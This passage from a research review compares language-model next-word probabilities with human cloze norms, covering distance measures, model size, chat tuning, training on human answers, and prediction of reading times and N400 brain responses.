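where r is the ordinary correlation, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across sentences, and h and m stand for humans and model. The two summaries can disagree. With its better prompt for each method, GPT-4o had a smaller average error from top-20 lists (0.88 bits, against 0.98 from sampling) but a lower concordance (0.41 against 0.51). A model that gave every sentence the same middling entropy could do fairly well on average error, and its concordance would be zero.

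A more basic limitation of entropy is that it ignores which words receive the probabilities. If people complete the toast sentence with *butter* (0.6), *jam* (0.3) and *honey* (0.1), and a model gives the same probabilities to *gravel*, *sand* and *cement*, the two distributions have identical entropy but no words in common. The table compares five imaginary models with these human responses. For ECE, it assumes many contexts with the same probabilities, and actual next words that follow the human proportions.

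| Model's probabilities for *butter*, *jam*, *honey* | ECE, majority answer | ECE, actual words | TVD | KL (bits) | Rank correlation | Entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | −0.41 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 | +0.26 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.29 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 (*gravel*, *sand*, *cement*) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | infinite | undefined | 0 |

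ECE computed against the majority human answer ranks the overconfident model above the perfect copy of the human distribution. TVD and KL rank the copy first but don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The sign of the entropy error does, so reporting entropy error alongside either TVD or the log score would be reasonable for most purposes.

### Scoring groups of words

Exact matching counts *couch* as a complete miss when people said *sofa*, so Ilia and Aziz also scored models by part of speech and by meaning. For part of speech, a program used the context to label each answer as a noun, verb and so on, and they computed TVD between the human and model label proportions. For meaning, they represented each word as a list of numbers that reflects how it is used and sorted these lists into clusters. They then computed TVD between the total probabilities that people and the model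 gave each cluster. Words without such a list formed a separate group.

Merging words can lower TVD but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a group. If half of the participants say *sofa* and half say *couch*, a model that gives *sofa* a probability of 1 has a TVD of 0.5 by word and 0 by meaning. A model that predicts *gravel* where people say *butter* can have a perfect score by part of speech, because both words are nouns. If all words were in one group, every model would have a perfect score. A lower distance after grouping is therefore not evidence that a model uses context well. Comparing it with the distance between two groups of people is more useful, because that distance also falls when the same words are merged.

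### Reading a score against the noise floor

The same caution applies to every score, because each one compares the model with a sample of human answers. Even a perfect model has a TVD and a KL divergence above zero, and its entropy looks too high compared with the raw human entropy. Its rank correlation is below 1 because the order of the rare answers in the sample is due to chance.

Baan and colleagues built a human comparison by drawing 20 of the 100 judgments for each item and scoring them against all 100. Because the 20 judgments were part of the 100, they look closer to the full set than they should. By the usual formula for sampling error, an independent group of 20 would be about 22% further from the full set. A perfect model would be half as far from it as the drawn group.

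A simulation can give the right floor for any of these scores. For each context, the researcher draws as many answers from the model's distribution as there were participants, scores the model against those answers, and repeats this many times. The average is the score the model would get if people's answers followed its probabilities. If the score against real answers is clearly worse, sampling error does not explain the difference. The test is too lenient when the model spreads its probability too widely, because the simulated answers are then too varied and the floor is too high. In that case, the entropy error should be well above its simulated value.

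## How closely language models reproduce human answers

Researchers have not yet found a language model that reproduces people's answers as closely as sampling error would allow. The size of the gap depends on the model, the score used and how the model's answers are obtained. Most of the models tested are now old, and comparisons made before 2025 are best treated as historical evidence.

### Whole distributions on the Provo passages

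Ilia and Aziz sampled whole words from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for all 2,687 contexts they took from the Provo Corpus. They then computed the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's answers and the human answers. They also tested BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on a random 669 of the contexts, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on 500.

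| Source of the answers | Answers per context | Average TVD | ECE, actual next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the participants, against the other half | about 20 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.5 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM | 40 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 times | 40 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 40 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

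The gap of 0.22 between GPT-2 and the human halves is probably too small, because the human figure contains much more sampling error. Each half has about 20 answers, while GPT-2's score compares 1,000 sampled words with about 40 human answers. Under the normal approximation, the distance from sampling alone is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m answers. A model with exactly the right probabilities would therefore average about 0.21 with 1,000 sampled words and 0.30 with 40. Rare words make these estimates too low, so the real values are probably somewhat higher, but still below the human halves' 0.42.

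The most common answer to a Provo context made up about 40% of responses on average. A predictor that always gave that word a probability of 1 would therefore have an average TVD of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.61 of the best model in the table. This predictor would have an unfair advantage because it would need to see the human answers first, but 0.61 is still a poor score for a model that can spread its probability over the whole vocabulary.

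Most of the models have better ECE than people, including the ChatGPT lists, which had the worst TVD of all. The lists do better on ECE because each word in a list of 40 different words has a share of only 1/40, and this low confidence fairly closely matches how seldom the top answer is right.

Lowering GPT-2's temperature to 0.5, which concentrates probability on the most likely words, improved its TVD by 0.03 but made its ECE much worse. The improvement seems surprising because Smith and Levy found that cloze answers have a flatter distribution than real text. GPT-2 may give too much probability to words that people would not write. But a TVD computed from 40 answers also improves when a model drops rare words, because most of them will be missing from so small a sample even if the model's probabilities for them are right. The gain is small enough that either explanation could account for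 it.

Ilia and Aziz also checked whether GPT-2 did badly because the Provo passages differ from its training text. They trained its last two layers on 30 passages at a time and tested it on others. The average TVD was 0.66, no better than before. Thirty passages of about 50 words are very little text, so the result rules out only a mismatch that a small amount of extra training could fix.

GPT-2's predictions differed more from people's after numerals and adjectives, which nouns usually follow, and less after prepositions. Context length made no difference. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) had already reported a similar result from comparing three neural models with Luke and Christianson's data. The models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially nouns, verbs and other content words.

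Ilia and Aziz found the same pattern when they grouped the answers by part of speech or by meaning, which suggests that the errors are not all harmless ones such as *couch* for *sofa*. The models were still further from people than the two halves were from each other. The programs that label and group words make mistakes, so these distances are approximate. To gauge the size of the gap, the researchers replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with ones estimated from human answers. They had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between two groups of people.

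### Too little probability for popular answers

Language models tend to give the popular answers in Peelle and colleagues' norms far too little probability. The best model that Jacobs and Grobol tested was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on deduplicated text. Its probabilities correlated with the human proportions at 0.49. Words that 75% of people gave received a probability of about 0.25 on average. The averages were much closer to the human proportions for words that almost everyone or almost nobody gave.

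Little of this is due to sampling error, since the standard error of each proportion is at most 0.05. More of it comes from the task, because Pythia could also assign probability to words such as *some* or *a*, which participants could not use.

Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the words that people gave removes this difference. Jacobs and Grobol report that after rescaling, Pythia still gave most answers too little probability and perhaps gave the most popular ones slightly too much. The human and model probabilities now have the same total for each sentence, so too little on some answers means too much on others. The drop from 0.75 to 0.25 therefore seems to combine two errors of unknown size. Pythia puts probability on words that could not end the sentence, and it divides the rest differently than people do.

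Rankings support the idea that the models divide probability wrongly. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* ranked only the words that people had given, so probability on *some* or *a* generally did not lower the correlation. The rank correlation was still below 0.5 for every Pythia model, although ties among rare answers make a high value hard to reach. Among all its predictions, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked people's most common answer first for only 28% of sentences. Its top 40 predictions never included more than about ten of the human answers.

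In European Portuguese, models also give popular words less probability than people do, by a similar amount. *Word Predictability in Portuguese* (Aristia, 2026) used 117 sentences adapted from Frade and colleagues, each with a target noun. On average, 73% of participants gave the target, while two Portuguese models, Gervásio and Tucano, gave it average probabilities of 0.23 and 0.24. Aristia had normed the article and the noun in separate studies, so the context for the noun presumably included the article. If so, a function word was less likely to come next, and the gap more likely arose because the models divided probability poorly among nouns. The rank correlations between model probabilities and human shares were only 0.25 for Gervásio and 0.36 for Tucano. Every target had a human share of at least 41%, and such a narrow range usually lowers correlations.

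Different models also make much the same errors. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, with the norms of Peelle and colleagues. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one normally produces probabilities. They applied that final step to every earlier layer to see how the predictions develop. The correlation with the human norms generally rose from layer to layer and was highest at the last one, where Pythia reached a rank correlation of 0.45. Pythia's probabilities for human answers increased gradually across the layers, while those of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed sharply at the very end.

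The final probabilities of Pythia and GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.92, about twice as high as the correlation between Pythia's and people's. Averaging the two models would therefore bring them little closer to human answers. They may share errors because both learned to predict written text. Smith and Levy found only a moderate correlation between cloze answers and web text, so even a perfect predictor of text might not match the norms much better.

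### Larger models and longer training

Models that predict text better usually match human answers better as well. Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, measured the average KL divergence of five models from the Provo answers:

- 3.89 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences
- 3.74 for an LSTM, a small neural network of an older type
- 3.27 for Transformer-XL
- 2.39 for XLNet
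- 2.30 for a large version of GPT-2

The five models came in exactly the same order when the researchers scored them on the words that actually came next in the passages.

Larger models match human answers better, but the benefit of size shrinks quickly. Among the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the rank correlation with people rose with size but gained little above 410 million. BLOOM has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 that Ilia and Aziz tested, but its TVD was only 0.03 lower. Longer training also helped only up to a point. In *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, the correlation for Pythia-160M levelled off after about 50,000 of 143,000 training steps, and Jacobs and Grobol saw the fit decline slightly at the longest training times. Removing duplicate documents from the training text usually improved the fit.

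Larger models may match human answers better because they rely less on short word sequences, which are only weakly related to those answers. Jacobs and Grobol scored each possible answer by how often it followed the preceding four words in Wikipedia. These scores correlated at 0.57 with the predictions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, at 0.44 with those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and at only 0.18 with human answers. A word's overall frequency had almost no correlation with how often people gave it (0.007).

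Model size made less difference to how closely predictions matched human answers in meaning. For each word, the researchers found the 20 other words most similar in meaning, once among people's answers and once among a model's predictions. The two sets overlapped by 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for a model 40 times larger.

### How varied the answers are

Comparing entropies is a weaker test, because entropy ignores which words people and models choose. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues compared several models' entropies with those of human answers in English and German. They gave the open models the unfinished sentence itself. They prompted GPT-4o either broadly, inviting creative answers, or strictly, requiring one plausible word. In the table, bias is the average signed difference from the human entropy, and error is the average absolute difference, both in bits.

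| Model | English: bias / error / concordance | German: bias / error / concordance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL; German GPT-2 | +1.64 / 1.71 / 0.23 | +1.66 / 1.89 / 0.27 |
| RoBERTa; GottBERT | +0.96 / 1.32 / 0.32 | +1.20 / 1.56 / 0.33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.40 / 1.04 / 0.47 | +0.75 / 1.46 / 0.32 |
| GPT-4o, top 20 tokens, broad prompt | −0.40 / 0.88 / 0.41 | −1.04 / 1.30 / 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, top 20 tokens, strict prompt | −1.54 / 1.59 / 0.23 | −1.80 / 1.83 / 0.33 |
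| GPT-4o, 100 samples, broad prompt | +1.06 / 1.23 / 0.34 | +1.41 / 1.56 / 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, 100 samples, strict prompt | −0.61 / 0.98 / 0.51 | −0.80 / 1.05 / 0.69 |

GPT-4o had the smallest average error and the highest concordance in both languages, but an error of 0.88 bits is still large, equivalent to being wrong by a factor of 1.8 about the number of equally likely words. Errors on single sentences ranged from 4 bits too low to 3 bits too high. For many sentences, GPT-4o gave the same word every time, which produced an entropy of zero.

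The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. With 100 samples per English sentence, switching prompts changed GPT-4o's average entropy by 1.68 bits, while GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 differed from each other by 1.24 bits. GPT-4o was also tested with two prompts and two methods, which gave it four chances to do well, while each open model had one. In English, Llama 2 had a higher concordance than three of GPT-4o's four versions. The evidence that GPT-4o is closest to people is therefore weaker than its best scores suggest.

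Some of the bias may be in the human figures. Peelle and colleagues' participants gave about 17 different answers per sentence, so the Miller–Madow formula would raise the average human entropy by about 0.1 bits, and by more in open contexts. That correction would explain part of Llama 2's excess of 0.40 but little of GPT-2 XL's 1.64, although some of GPT-2 XL's excess could come from words such as *a*.

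GPT-4o's best concordance was higher in German than in English, but so was its best average error. The Munich sentences range from completely predictable to extremely open, which makes a high concordance easier to reach, so we can't conclude from these figures that GPT-4o imitates German speakers better than English speakers.

### Base models and chat models

Chat models have done worse than base models at reproducing human word distributions on the Provo passages. Ilia and Aziz measured a TVD of 0.76 for ChatGPT, which they asked the same question 40 times, and 0.61 for BLOOM. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) found a larger difference on a test set of Provo passages, with 0.81 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.61 for GPT-2. They drew 40 words per context from each model, so unequal sample sizes do not explain the difference they found.

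The main problem seems to be repetition. Ilia and Aziz noticed that ChatGPT's answers hardly varied, so they also tried asking it for a list. If a model always gives the same word, its TVD is 1 minus the share of people who gave that word. A TVD of 0.76 would then mean that about 24% of people, on average, gave ChatGPT's word, while about 40% gave the most popular one. ChatGPT therefore also seems to have missed the most popular answer fairly often.

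Ilia and Aziz attribute ChatGPT's worse result to training on human feedback, the step that turns a base model into an assistant. Their data don't isolate the effect of that training, because ChatGPT also differed from GPT-2 and BLOOM in size and training text, and it answered a request for "a plausible continuation" instead of simply continuing the passage. None of these comparisons uses the same model before and after instruction tuning, which would test the explanation more directly.

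Some evidence suggests that the way a model is prompted matters. Llama 2 7B Chat is also a chat model, but its entropy in English was slightly too high when the prompt contained only the unfinished sentence. A better prompt helped Mistral only slightly, however. When Groot and colleagues included one context and the answers of 39 people in Mistral's prompt, its TVD on other contexts fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

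### Spoken stories and repeated text

Norms for written sentences may overstate how well models match people who are listening. In *Humans diverge from language models when predicting spoken language*, Botch and Finn (2024) used a story from The Moth, a storytelling podcast. One group of 150 people heard the story, and another 150 read it word by word at the speed of the recording. The story paused before selected content words so that participants could guess the next word. Each person was asked to guess fewer than 5% of the words, which limited the disruption to the story. Botch and Finn compared the guesses with those of nine language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and examined GPT-2 XL in more detail.

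GPT-2 XL matched readers' predictions more closely than listeners'. Its probabilities for the actual next words had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the share of readers who guessed them and 0.39 with the share of listeners. Its confidence in its top answer also followed readers' agreement more closely than listeners' (0.33 against 0.27). The KL divergence was significantly lower for readers too, though the researchers first rescaled the model's probabilities over the words people gave. Intonation and timing could plausibly explain the difference, because listeners can use them but the model receives only text.

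People's most common guess was right more often than the top prediction of any of the nine models, and listeners did best. This result depends partly on the design, because participants had followed the story from the beginning while the models saw only the previous 100 words. Each group also made about 50 guesses per word, and the most common of 50 guesses should be more accurate than a typical person's guess.

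Models can also differ from people in how well they remember earlier text. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) traced the difference in predictions of repeated text to a few attention heads in a middle layer, which let the model draw on earlier words. When they biased these heads toward recent words, the model behaved much more like people. Perfect memory of a passage may help a model predict its repetition, but it makes the model's predictions less like those of people, who partly forget what they read.

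### Training models on human answers

Every comparison of language models with the written norms has found a difference too large for sampling error to explain, and this difference has shrunk only slowly as models have grown. Some researchers have therefore tried training models on the human answers.

Eisape and colleagues called their version cloze distillation. They took the LSTM and trained it further on the Provo passages with a loss that combines two aims:

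α × (KL divergence from the human answers) + (1 − α) × (surprisal of the actual next word)

With α at 0 the model is trained only on the text, and with α at 1 only on the participants' answers. The researchers tested 21 values of α, holding out each of the 55 passages in turn. On held-out passages, the KL divergence fell from 3.8 with α at 0 to 3.6 with α at 0.65, the best value. Training on human answers alone gave a worse match than this mix. The improvement was small compared with the differences between models. The large GPT-2 had a divergence of 2.30 without any training on human answers.

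Groot and colleagues used newer methods to train GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about four-fifths of the Provo passages, then tested them on the rest. They trained GPT-2 on the whole distribution of answers to each context. They gave Mistral the same request many times, each time with a different participant's answer, so common answers appeared more often. For comparison, they also trained both models on the actual next words and on only the most common human answer.

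| Training on Provo | TVD, GPT-2 | TVD, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Actual next words | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human answers | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the actual text barely improved the models' match to human answers, so unfamiliarity with the passages or the format doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Learning which answer is most popular accounted for about 90% of GPT-2's gain from training on human answers and 80% of Mistral's. Training on the full set of answers still made Mistral's predictions much more varied, but it barely changed the entropy of GPT-2's.

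Mistral's score of 0.499 is close to the human 0.443 partly because the human halves again have only about 20 answers each, which raises the human score. By the same approximation as before, a perfect model with 40 samples would score about 0.31. The training and test answers also came from the same pool of students at one university, so some of what the models learned may be how these students complete a cloze task, including the habits that make cloze answers differ from text.

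GPT-2 improved almost as much when trained on 16 answers per context as on all 40. The model learns from about 2,000 contexts at once, so sampling errors in different contexts tend to cancel out during training. They can't cancel out in a test of a single context, so this result doesn't show that 16 answers are enough to estimate a distribution.

Training on varied answers could also teach a model to be uncertain where only one answer is right. To check this, Groot and colleagues turned 55 factual questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War. Mistral gave the expected word 59% of the time before training and 13% after training on all the human answers. Training on the actual Provo text had already lowered the figure to 23%, so most of the loss had little to do with variety. GPT-2's accuracy rose from 3% to 4%. The scoring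 required an exact match, and one of the paper's three example targets, the name of Darth Vader's ship, is misspelled. The researchers call these results preliminary. A fairer test would mix factual sentences into the training data and see whether a model can learn to vary its answers where several words fit while staying certain where only one is right.

### Newer models

The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-4o and Tucano, date from 2024. No published studies appear to have tested the leading models of 2026 against word-prediction norms. Two papers from 2026 are related but do not fill this gap. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) gives base and instruction-tuned models 84 sentences from Peelle and colleagues, but it measures how much a word's earlier appearance helps a model produce it. *Correlating Language Model Surprisal With Cloze and Plausibility* (2026) tests small models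 on 660 new items whose target words cover the full range of predictability.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task, in which people and models label the emotion in a text. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares the entropy of the human labels for each text with the entropy of a model's labels. The rank correlation was 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about the same as for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B (0.22) and Qwen3-8B (0.24). A much older RoBERTa model trained on human labels reached 0.47. Newer models evidently don't show human-like uncertainty on every task, and training on human responses again helped more than using a newer model. But choosing among a fixed set of emotions is very different from supplying the next word, so these results can't replace a test on the norms.

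Such a test would be laborious for commercial models that no longer report token probabilities, because researchers would have to estimate the probabilities by sampling answers. Collecting 100 answers for each of Peelle and colleagues' sentences would take 308,500 requests per model and prompt. A random sample of 500 sentences would take 50,000 requests and still estimate the model's average distance from human answers fairly precisely.

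## Human answers and model surprisal as predictors of reading times and brain responses

Researchers can also compare cloze answers and model probabilities indirectly, by testing which better predicts other people's reading times and brain responses to the same text. Readers spend less time on a word they expect, and their brains respond to it less strongly, so a good measure of their expectations should predict both. In most of these comparisons, at least one language model has done better than the cloze answers, partly because there are so few answers per context.

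### How to compare two predictors

Reading times come from two kinds of experiment. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera follows the eyes. First-pass duration is the time from when the eyes land on a word until they leave it in either direction. Go-past duration starts at the same moment but ends only when the eyes move to the right of the word, so it includes any rereading of earlier words.

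Long or rare words take longer to read in any context, so researchers first fit a baseline regression that predicts reading time from length, frequency and position. The regression gives each possible reading time a probability density, which is highest at the predicted time. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log densities of the observed times. If adding surprisal to the regression raises the log-likelihood, surprisal helps predict reading time.

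To compare cloze with a model, researchers fit one regression with cloze, one with the model's surprisal, and one with both. If the regression with both predicts better than the one with cloze alone, but no better than the one with surprisal alone, then surprisal contains all the useful information in the cloze answers, and more.

The gains are very small. In *Clozing the Gap*, adding the best version of cloze surprisal raised the log-likelihood by 153.8 over roughly 220,000 reading times, or 0.0007 per reading time. Predictability explains very little about how long a person spends on a single word, so telling two good predictors apart takes a lot of data.

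### GPT-2 against the norms

Nair and Oh used the smallest version of GPT-2 and three sets of texts for which both norms and reading times exist.

| Text | Readers | Measure | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 sentence triplets | 216 | self-paced reading | no significant difference |
| Provo passages | 84 | first-pass duration | GPT-2 |
| Provo passages | 84 | go-past duration | GPT-2 |
| 361 sentences from online novels | 117 | self-paced reading | no significant difference |
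| 205 of the same sentences | 48 | first-pass duration | GPT-2 |
| 205 of the same sentences | 48 | go-past duration | GPT-2 |

For all four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2 surprisal improved a regression that already contained cloze surprisal, but adding cloze surprisal did not improve one that already contained GPT-2 surprisal. Neither type of surprisal predicted self-paced reading times well.

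Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, also found that GPT-2 predicted first-pass and go-past durations on Provo significantly better than cloze did. They used a more flexible regression but the same reading times, so their result is only partly independent support. De Varda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models also did better than cloze.

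Nair and Oh then changed GPT-2's probabilities in three ways to find out where its advantage came from.

They first replaced the model's exact probabilities with counts from a sample of as many words per context as there were human answers, and smoothed these counts in the same way as the norms. With 40 answers and their formula, a word's surprisal can only range from 2.5 bits, if everyone gave it, to 7.9 bits, if nobody did. Words with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.000005 will usually both be missing from the sample and get the same value, although their true surprisals differ by 10 bits.

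In another version, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into 80 groups of related words and gave each word the total probability of its group, to remove distinctions such as the one between *couch* and *sofa*. But this also removes much larger distinctions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an average group contains more than 600, and one group included *leg*, *heart*, *wings* and *lung*. The results were similar with up to 1,000 groups, which would still average about 50 tokens each.

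Finally, they removed all tokens that occur less than once in 100,000 words and rescaled the rest. Each removed token then got the same small probability in every context.

All three changes made GPT-2 significantly worse at predicting reading times. Some loss was expected because each change discards information, so the size of the loss matters more. When GPT-2 was limited to as many samples as the norms have answers, it no longer predicted reading times better than cloze did. On the Provo passages, cloze now added information that the reduced GPT-2 lacked. People's answers are therefore at least as informative about reading as GPT-2's predictions when both are measured equally coarsely.

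The losses were smaller for the sentences from novels because those sentences contain only common words, so removing rare words changed little. Nair and Oh suggest that norms with more answers might predict reading times better. But their experiment made the model coarser, and only a larger norming study could show how much finer norms would improve the predictions.

They also tried to get more from the existing answers by giving each word credit for similar words that participants had written, so that *couch* counted partly toward *sofa*. This predicted reading times poorly, which suggests that simply counting answers is a reasonable method.

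### The N400

The N400 is a negative swing in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person sees or hears a word. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it in 1980 using sentences such as "He takes his coffee with cream and dog". Every word produces an N400, which is smaller when the context supports the word. Researchers typically measure it by averaging the voltage from about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word at electrodes over the middle and back of the head.

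*So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) compared cloze with eight language models, using brain recordings of 334 people from nine British laboratories. The cloze norms had only 30 answers per sentence. The researchers excluded words that no participant had given, because models can distinguish between such words and cloze can't.

GPT-3 surprisal predicted the N400 best. The data supported the regression with GPT-3 surprisal about 50 times as strongly as the one with cloze surprisal, and adding cloze surprisal to the GPT-3 regression did not improve it significantly. ALBERT and RoBERTa also did better than cloze, but by less (ratios of about 8 and 3). The other five models did worse than cloze. They included a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, so thirty human answers per sentence were enough to predict the N400 better than a fairly large model, even though GPT-2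 usually predicts eye movements better than cloze does.

GPT-3's lead was much larger in a study by Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, *Strong Prediction*, but the design put cloze at a disadvantage. Fifty people read sentences with four kinds of ending:

| Ending of "On his vacation, he got some much needed ___" | Average cloze probability for this kind of ending |
|---|---|
| *rest* (most common answer) | 49.8% |
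| *relaxation* (related to the most common answer) | 2.3% |
| *sun* (unrelated but plausible) | 2.3% |
| *airlines* (implausible) | 0% |

GPT-3 surprisal raised the log-likelihood by about 63, while cloze probability raised it by about 16. Cloze probability could hardly have done well, because the researchers had matched the related and unrelated endings on it.

The related endings produced almost the same N400 as the most common answers, although people gave them about a twentieth as often. This is a problem for using the N400 to judge probabilities. GPT-3 surprisal did not fully account for the similarity either. Expecting *rest* may also prepare the brain for words with similar meanings. If so, an improbable word can produce a small N400 because it resembles what the reader expected.

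### Where human judgments do better

In Smith and Levy's reading experiment, cloze answers predicted reading times better than probabilities from web text did. De Varda and colleagues later compared cloze answers, ratings and models on the 205 sentences that Nair and Oh used for eye tracking. For the ratings, participants scored how much they would expect each word from 1 to 5. The table shows how much adding each predictor to a baseline regression increased the log-likelihood.

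| Measure | Ratings | Cloze surprisal | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation | 5.0 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| First-pass duration | 9.1 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Go-past duration | 6.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Self-paced reading | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| N400 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 24.3 | 25.9 |

Even on the first fixation, cloze practically tied with the smaller GPT-2, so the evidence against the general superiority of models comes mainly from the ratings. When the researchers also accounted for the properties of preceding words, which can slow reading of the current word, the ratings scored highest on every reading measure.

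In the study, ratings predicted the N400 better than any set of probabilities did, even though ratings do not form a probability distribution. This complicates using reading data to validate such a distribution.

The reader's task also affects whether cloze or surprisal better predicts the N400. In *The predictive power of Cloze probability vs. LLM surprisal for N400 amplitude*, Schulz, Nakamura and colleagues analyzed recordings from German speakers who either just read for comprehension or also had to complete a sentence after each trial. Surprisal from a German model, LLäMmlein, best predicted the N400 in ordinary reading, but cloze did better than all four models tested when participants also had to produce words. Having to complete sentences seems to make people commit more strongly to the most likely word, as the cloze task also requires. The reader's task does not change which words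 writers use, so at least one of the two results must reflect something other than how accurately the probabilities describe text.

### Is the effect linear or logarithmic?

Researchers also disagree about how reading time depends on probability. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) argue that readers prepare for possible words in proportion to their probabilities, so reading time falls linearly as probability rises. On the competing view, readers constantly revise their interpretation of the sentence, and words that require larger revisions take longer to read. Under the usual assumptions, the size of the revision equals the word's surprisal, so reading time should depend on the logarithm of probability.

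Brothers and Kuperberg used sentence triplets with average cloze probabilities of 0.91, 0.20 and 0.01. If cloze probability affects reading time linearly, the drop from 0.91 to 0.20 should slow readers almost four times as much as the drop from 0.20 to 0.01. If the effect is logarithmic, the second drop should slow them about twice as much as the first, because it adds 4.3 bits of surprisal, compared with 2.2 for the first.

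Brothers and Kuperberg found that word probability had a linear effect on self-paced reading times. This contradicted Smith and Levy (2013), who had found a logarithmic effect across probabilities that varied by a factor of a million. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Is the relationship between word probability and processing difficulty linear or logarithmic?*, suggested that the results might conflict because some studies use cloze probabilities and others use probabilities estimated from text.

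The shape of the predictability effect seems to depend partly on how word probability is estimated. Brothers and Kuperberg found a linear effect on reading times using cloze probabilities, but when Shain and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with GPT-2 probabilities, which fitted it equally well, the effect looked logarithmic.

But most other evidence favors a logarithmic effect, even when predictability is measured with cloze. Shain and colleagues found a logarithmic effect across six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points, using language models, and again on Provo, using the cloze norms. Across Nair and Oh's six measures, cloze surprisal raised the log-likelihood by about 150, compared with 92 for raw cloze probability.

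Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated Brothers and Kuperberg's experiment with the same sentences but tracked readers' eyes. According to the abstract of their preprint, *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, predictability had a clearly logarithmic effect on early eye movements, especially with GPT-2 probabilities. Brothers and Kuperberg's linear result may therefore be specific to self-paced reading, to cloze, or to the combination.

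Which errors in a distribution matter for reading depends on how a word's probability affects reading time. If the effect were linear, the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 would hardly change reading time, and norms with 100 answers would be precise enough for most purposes. If the effect is logarithmic, that difference amounts to 6.6 bits of surprisal, slightly more than the difference between 0.9 and 0.01. Reading times then depend heavily on improbable words, which the norms measure worst. A model could therefore score well on total variation distance, to which such words contribute little, and still predict reading times badly.

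### Larger models fit answers better and reading times worse

Larger Pythia models match cloze answers better than smaller ones, but smaller models tend to predict reading times better. Shain and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times significantly better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. De Varda and colleagues also found that smaller models predicted eye movements slightly better in both model families they tested.

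The N400 results seem to resemble those for cloze answers more than those for reading times. GPT-3 predicted the N400 better than GPT-2 did in the British recordings, but size made little difference among the GPT-2 models that de Varda and colleagues tested.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) concluded in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* that the reversal is not caused by the reading materials appearing in the larger models' training data. This was a possible explanation because a model that has memorized a passage assigns higher probabilities to its unusual words than a new reader would. Shain and colleagues note that all their reading materials are available online and may have been in GPT-3's training data. Oh, Zhu and Schuler searched the training data of Pythia and GPT-2 models for sequences from five sets of reading materials, then used the same method to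 select training data for a second study.

A model can also memorize many word sequences from its training data without having seen the test passage. De Varda and colleagues cite the proposal that larger models memorize more of these sequences, which makes their expectations less like a reader's. This could explain the reading-time results, but on its own it does not explain why larger models match cloze answers better.

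To explain both trends, Jacobs and Grobol suggest that people completing a sentence rely more on its meaning and on distant context, while ordinary reading depends more on short word sequences and on what the eyes can see. Larger models rely less on short sequences, so they should predict answers better and reading worse. Results from de Varda and colleagues give this some support, since a simple model that counts four-word sequences predicted go-past durations slightly better than GPT-2 (9.7 against 9.1). But Jacobs and Grobol did not analyze reading times, and nobody appears to have tested the explanation by changing how much people rely on meaning while they read.

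### Why a good fit does not make the probabilities right

A language model's surprisals could predict reading times perfectly even if its probability distribution were wrong. The regression estimates how many milliseconds reading time increases per bit of surprisal, so halving every surprisal would double that estimate and leave the predictions unchanged.

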